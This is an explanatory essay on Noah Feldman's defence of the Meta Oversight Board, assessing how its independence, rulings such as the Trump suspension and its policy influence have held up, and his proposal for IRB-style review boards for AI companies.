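Facebook restored the post. In an update to *Oversight Board Selects Case on Hydroxychloroquine, Azithromycin and COVID-19* (2020), it promised to look for identical posts in a similar context and to act on them if it had the "technical and operational capacity". It said it would review the recommendations and then respond. Facebook did not have to clarify the rule that the Board had found too vague, because that part of the ruling was only advisory. In a later COVID-19 case, from Brazil, the Board was still asking Facebook to adopt the milder measures.

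## Feldman's defence of the Board and how it has held up

Feldman made most of his public defence of the Board between 2019 and 2021, when it had little record to judge. He had to answer complaints that Facebook had created the Board for selfish reasons and that its powers were too small to matter. He also had a stake in the debate. In July 2022 he told the podcast host Tim Ferriss (2022) that he still advised Meta on free speech and sometimes advised other companies, such as TikTok, so he would not "claim to be wholly objective".

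### The argument from self-interest

Many critics thought Facebook wanted the Board to take the blame for unpopular decisions and to keep governments from intervening. Accountable Tech wrote in 2020 that, on a cynical reading, the project was "a bill of goods" meant to protect the company's growth. *Facebook's long-awaited oversight board is a clever sham*, a commentary reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, argued that the Board gave Facebook cover for "socially irresponsible profit-seeking".

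Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, a researcher at ETH Zurich who responded to Feldman's 2020 talk for GovAI, made a more careful version of the charge. She admired the Board's design but worried that it would distract regulators. Facebook had created it partly to win back trust after Russian interference in the 2016 US election and the violence in Myanmar. But a body that reviews posts one at a time can do little about coordinated campaigns or the algorithms that choose what users see. It also could not act fast enough to stop a livestream like that of the 2019 Christchurch shooting. If lawmakers treated the Board as the remedy for these problems, they might not act on the problems themselves.

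Feldman conceded that Facebook had acted out of self-interest. Its managers have a legal duty to shareholders, he said, and would have breached it by giving away power if they believed this would hurt the company. He then challenged critics to name anyone who had given up power without expecting to gain by it. Dictators would like to remain dictators, but their regimes are often unstable and they are often killed, so some find it safer to share power.

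This shows that a selfish founder can create a real check on his own power, but not that Facebook did so, since a company might gain even more by only pretending. Feldman answered that companies now face too much scrutiny to get away with a sham, and that to win trust they have to provide real independence and publish real reasons. He admitted that this was an empirical claim, and that a company's best strategy might still be to appear to share power while keeping it.

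Klonick heard a director of policy at Facebook joke about that strategy, wondering how often the company would have to lose to the Board before people took it seriously. By Feldman's own argument, a self-interested company would make the same calculation in earnest, giving up only as much power as it must to be trusted. That amount depends on how closely outsiders can examine what the company does.

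A dispute over cross-check tested this. The programme gives certain users' posts extra review, so that Facebook is less likely to remove them by mistake. When the Board asked about it during the case on Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, Facebook replied that it covered only a small number of users. Documents leaked by a whistleblower exposed its true size, which was a few million users. Facebook had told the Board that this was small compared with its total number of users. Feldman discussed the episode with Jamal Greene, a Columbia law professor and then a co-chair of the Board, on his podcast Deep Background, in *Inside The Facebook Oversight Board* (2022). Greene said the claim was true only in a lawyerly way, and that Facebook had treated the Board as an adversary. The company promised fuller answers in future and asked the Board for advice on how to run cross-check.

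Feldman was partly right. The misleading answer came out, and Facebook had to become more open with the Board. But the Board had not been able to discover the problem alone. As Greene put it, "you don't always know what you don't know." The scrutiny meant to keep Facebook honest depended on a whistleblower, and no company can be relied on to have someone willing to come forward.

The evidence on Fischer's worry is more favourable to Feldman, because the Board did not stop lawmakers from legislating. Texas and Florida passed laws restricting how platforms moderate content. In 2022 the European Union adopted the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create, including their recommendation algorithms. Nobody can know whether legislators would have done more without the Board. Greene said the Board's scope was limited and that journalists,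 researchers and whistleblowers might be better placed to investigate the company's wider influence, so he did not present it as a substitute for outside pressure.

### The ruling on Trump

Facebook suspended Trump after his supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and referred the case to the Board. On 5 May the Board upheld the restriction but objected that Facebook had left it open-ended. According to Marketplace's *Is the Facebook Oversight Board something anyone actually needs?*, the Board told Facebook to write clearer rules and decide for itself whether the ban was permanent. Facebook set the suspension at two years, and Meta let Trump back in early 2023.

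Feldman called the ruling an "interim marker of success" in an October 2021 interview with Ferriss, *Noah Feldman on Hyper-Productivity, Learning 10+ Languages, DAOs* (2021). He had just said that the experiment would fail if the Board approved everything Facebook did, if Facebook ignored rulings it disliked, or if the public concluded after two years that the members weren't really independent. He would see it as a further sign of success if other technology companies found their own ways to share power.

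The Trump ruling was a good start by those tests. The Board refused to approve the suspension as it stood, and most of the press treated the decision as independent. Feldman acknowledged that the Board had "kind of split the difference", and that people would have been very angry if it had ordered Facebook to reinstate Trump.

Critics thought the compromise defeated the purpose of having a Board. The Real Facebook Oversight Board, a campaign group whose founders had expected the official Board to have no real power, said the ruling proved that the official Board was pointless. Feldman had used the handling of Trump's posts in 2020 as his example of a decision too important to leave to Zuckerberg. But when the Board reviewed Trump's suspension, it handed the hardest question, how long the suspension should last, back to Zuckerberg's company.

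The Board could fairly reply that courts often send a case back when an official has acted without a clear rule. If it had set the length of the ban, it would have been inventing a penalty for Facebook. Its involvement at least meant that Zuckerberg no longer made the decision alone. Marketplace also cites an article by Douek in *The Atlantic*, which argued that the Board, though flawed, was filling "an enormous legal void".

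By 2024 Douek had become more critical. She found that the Board often avoided a definite answer in its most prominent or difficult cases, which prolonged arguments it was supposed to settle. The Trump ruling was easier to defend as a single act of judicial restraint than as part of that pattern.

Feldman praised the ruling but was not comfortable with the ban. In 2022 he said it was hard to imagine a greater violation of the principle of free speech than keeping the most popular Republican politician off the major platforms. He also thought that whether to do so depended partly on how much danger American democracy was in. He valued the ruling mainly because of how the Board had reached it and because Facebook had not simply got what it wanted.

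### Could a weak Board grow stronger?

The other complaint was about the Board's narrow mandate. Klonick pointed out that if users could appeal only against takedowns, the Board might become a forum for trolls and extremists angry about being censored. Douek told her that leaving Facebook to refer cases about posts it has left up "stacks the deck" in the company's favour.

Feldman replied that constitutional courts have always acquired their power gradually, and have sometimes had to retreat after taking too much. He thought it made sense to start a radical experiment small. He also recalled that some people inside Facebook had feared the Board would be too powerful, and others that it would be purely symbolic. He told both groups that the risks were real but couldn't both come true. He argued that no corporate board would have approved a body it expected to destroy the company.

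The fear that the Board would be too strong explains why Facebook started small, but it doesn't show that the Board started with enough power.

The comparison with courts is also imperfect. A constitutional court can enlarge its role by interpreting a constitution that the government can't easily change, and officials may suffer politically for defying it. The Oversight Board can interpret its Charter generously, but it needs the company's cooperation to hear new kinds of appeals or to make its advice binding.

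Even so, the Board's role grew. In April 2021, slightly earlier than promised, Facebook began allowing appeals against decisions to leave content up. The company also began asking the Board for opinions on whole policies, including cross-check and the removal of COVID-19 misinformation. In 2022 the Board told Instagram to restore a music video removed at the request of London's Metropolitan Police. Greene said that Facebook had accepted a recommendation to be clearer about when governments ask it to remove posts. Douek, despite her criticisms, concluded that the Board had become meaningfully independent and had won reforms that activists had sought for years without success.

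Meta also kept funding the Board, committing another $150 million to the Trust in July 2022 on top of the original $130 million. With the new money, the Board avoided an early crisis, but the money came from the company it oversees, which was free not to give it.

Feldman's boldest claim, made in his 2020 talk, was that the Board could already tell Facebook, "we don't like your rules, write new ones in light of these values". He called this "a very, very great power".

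The Board can say this, but only as advice that Facebook may decline, as with the vague rule in the hydroxychloroquine case. Moderators can keep applying a rule to everyone else after the Board has criticised it.

By October 2021 Feldman was describing the Board's power more modestly. He told Ferriss that Facebook had promised to obey the Board's rulings, and that the Board could say so publicly if the company broke that promise. This works reasonably well for individual posts, since anyone can check whether Facebook has restored one, but less well for policy recommendations, because Facebook never promised to follow them.

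### Acceptance and results

Feldman had said the public's view after two years would be a test, and by that measure the Board did better than many people expected. Douek found that scepticism had receded and that journalists often reported the Board's decisions much as they would a court's. Westlaw and Lexis+, the main legal databases, carry its decisions, and the *Harvard Law Review* published a comment on one.

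Israel's Supreme Court has mentioned the Board in a judgment as an example of the due process that Meta offers its users. This comes close to Feldman's 2018 prediction that real courts would cite Facebook's opinions. But he expected judges to find the reasoning useful, whereas the Israeli court referred to the Board as a safeguard.

Douek thinks the Board's reasoning is one of its main weaknesses. The Board says it applies international human rights law, which was written mainly to restrain governments, but it has done little to explain how that law should change when a company makes the rules. Greene had acknowledged this difficulty to Feldman, saying that imprisoning political opponents and deciding whose posts to spread both regulate speech, but that values such as protection from hate speech deserve more weight on a platform. He also noted that the Board's opinions have to satisfy some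 twenty members. That may be one reason they so rarely commit to a theory of free speech.

Douek also criticises the Board for measuring its success by how many of its recommendations Meta carries out, rather than by whether users are better off as a result. For example, if Meta follows a recommendation to tell people which rule they broke, the Board can count it as implemented even if Meta goes on removing just as many posts by mistake. On its website, the Board describes its first five years more favourably, as a move "from bold experiment to essential institution". The reforms that Douek credits to the Board give that description some support, and much more than a count of implemented recommendations does.

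Douek's broader argument creates a problem for Feldman's tests. In 2020 he said legitimacy meant whether people ought to accept a decision. A year later he pointed to how the press and the public had received the Trump ruling, which is evidence of whether people do accept it. Douek warns that an institution can win this kind of acceptance by avoiding controversy. A Board that needs public respect has a reason to avoid decisions that would anger many people, and those are often the decisions Facebook created it to make.

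### Meta's 2025 changes and the 2026 elections

In January 2025 Meta announced that it was ending its outside fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxing its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. The Board could criticise the changes but not block them.

That month Ben Wyskida, a spokesman for the Real Facebook Oversight Board, called on the Board's members to resign. Fast Company's *What does Meta’s Oversight Board even do?* (2025) quotes him as saying, "The experiment has failed." That goes too far, since the Board could still overrule Meta on individual posts and had won changes that other critics could not. But Wyskida also said that Meta had "sidelined" the members, which was hard to dispute when it came to the company's general direction.

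The changes also complicate Feldman's original case. In 2018 he wanted a counterweight to the pressure on platforms to remove speech. Meta was now promising to remove less, but through an ordinary corporate decision that it could reverse in the same way. Feldman's published defence predates the changes. In a March 2023 interview with The Harvard Crimson, *Noah Feldman on Constitutions, Content Regulation, and Boaty McBoatface*, he still argued that "the final decision on content should not be made by the platform itself". He also said the Board had yet to give the public a vote on the rules, though he expected someone to solve the problems with online voting eventually.

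On 20 October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) published a statement by its co-chairs on Meta's handling of elections. Meta had wrongly removed an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, a prominent US protest movement, ahead of the midterm elections. It had also restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election, after applying its fraud rules too broadly. The co-chairs asked why cross-check, a programme that protects prominent users, had not covered the No Kings accounts. Five years earlier, the Board had been trying to find out how many people the programme covered.

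They also returned to the Board's recommendation, made after Brazil's 2022 election, that Meta publish measures of how well its election work succeeded. Meta reported figures such as the number of accounts it had removed, but four years after that election it still had no public measure of whether its enforcement was effective. The Board was complaining in public, as Feldman had said it would when the company fell short. Its complaints kept attention on the issue but had not led Meta to publish the measures.

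### Review boards for AI companies

By his 2020 talk, Feldman was already looking for institutions that might suit artificial intelligence better than a constitutional court. In 2019 Google had appointed an outside committee to advise it on AI and dissolved it almost immediately, after criticism of its membership. Feldman concluded from this that a group of advisers chosen by the company, with nothing else to support it, was too unstable.

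Feldman proposed a model based on the institutional review board (IRB), the committee that decides whether proposed research at a university or hospital is ethical enough to go ahead. An IRB belongs to the institution but usually has outside members, and the institution cannot overrule its refusals. A company could create one and fund it through a separate foundation, as Facebook had done with the Board. Or a non-profit or private firm could run review boards for companies to hire. He said he was "toying with" setting one up himself.

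Under this plan, a company would publicly promise to submit certain decisions about its AI, perhaps over the next two to five years, to a board of technical experts and ethicists that could block decisions as well as advise on them. Feldman gave the same reason he had given for Facebook's decision to share power. The company would want the board's approval because the public would trust it, but that approval would mean little if the board couldn't refuse it.

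His example was a lender that uses a secret algorithm to judge who is creditworthy. Even if the lender instructs the algorithm to ignore race, it may rely on other data that closely tracks race. The review board could inspect the system in confidence and report publicly on the methods the lender used to limit discrimination. Feldman mentioned the legal scholar Talia Gillis, who argues that the only reliable way to detect such discrimination is to run the algorithm and measure the results. A board that shared her view could require regular tests and publish the findings without revealing the algorithm.

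Unlike the Oversight Board, an AI review board of this kind could stop a company's plan before it took effect. But it would still depend on the company to submit to it. A firm that sells reviews also has a reason to please its clients, and a company that dislikes a strict board could hire a more lenient one next time.

In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), Suzanne Nossel draws on her experience as an Oversight Board member to assess what effective AI oversight would require. Her title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Feldman likewise proposed that a company bind itself before it is tempted, an arrangement that would fail if the company could back out whenever keeping its commitment became expensive.

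At the GovAI event, Dafoe suggested why that might happen. He said content moderation may be one of the easier things for a company to hand over, because the right decision about a post seldom conflicts with profit. He expected more trouble with advertising or with features that keep people hooked. Blocking the release of an AI product could cost a company far more than restoring a post, so the company has less self-interested reason to accept the board's decision.

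Feldman later worked with the AI company Anthropic on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees gain the power over time to elect a majority of the company's directors, according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped design the trust (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).
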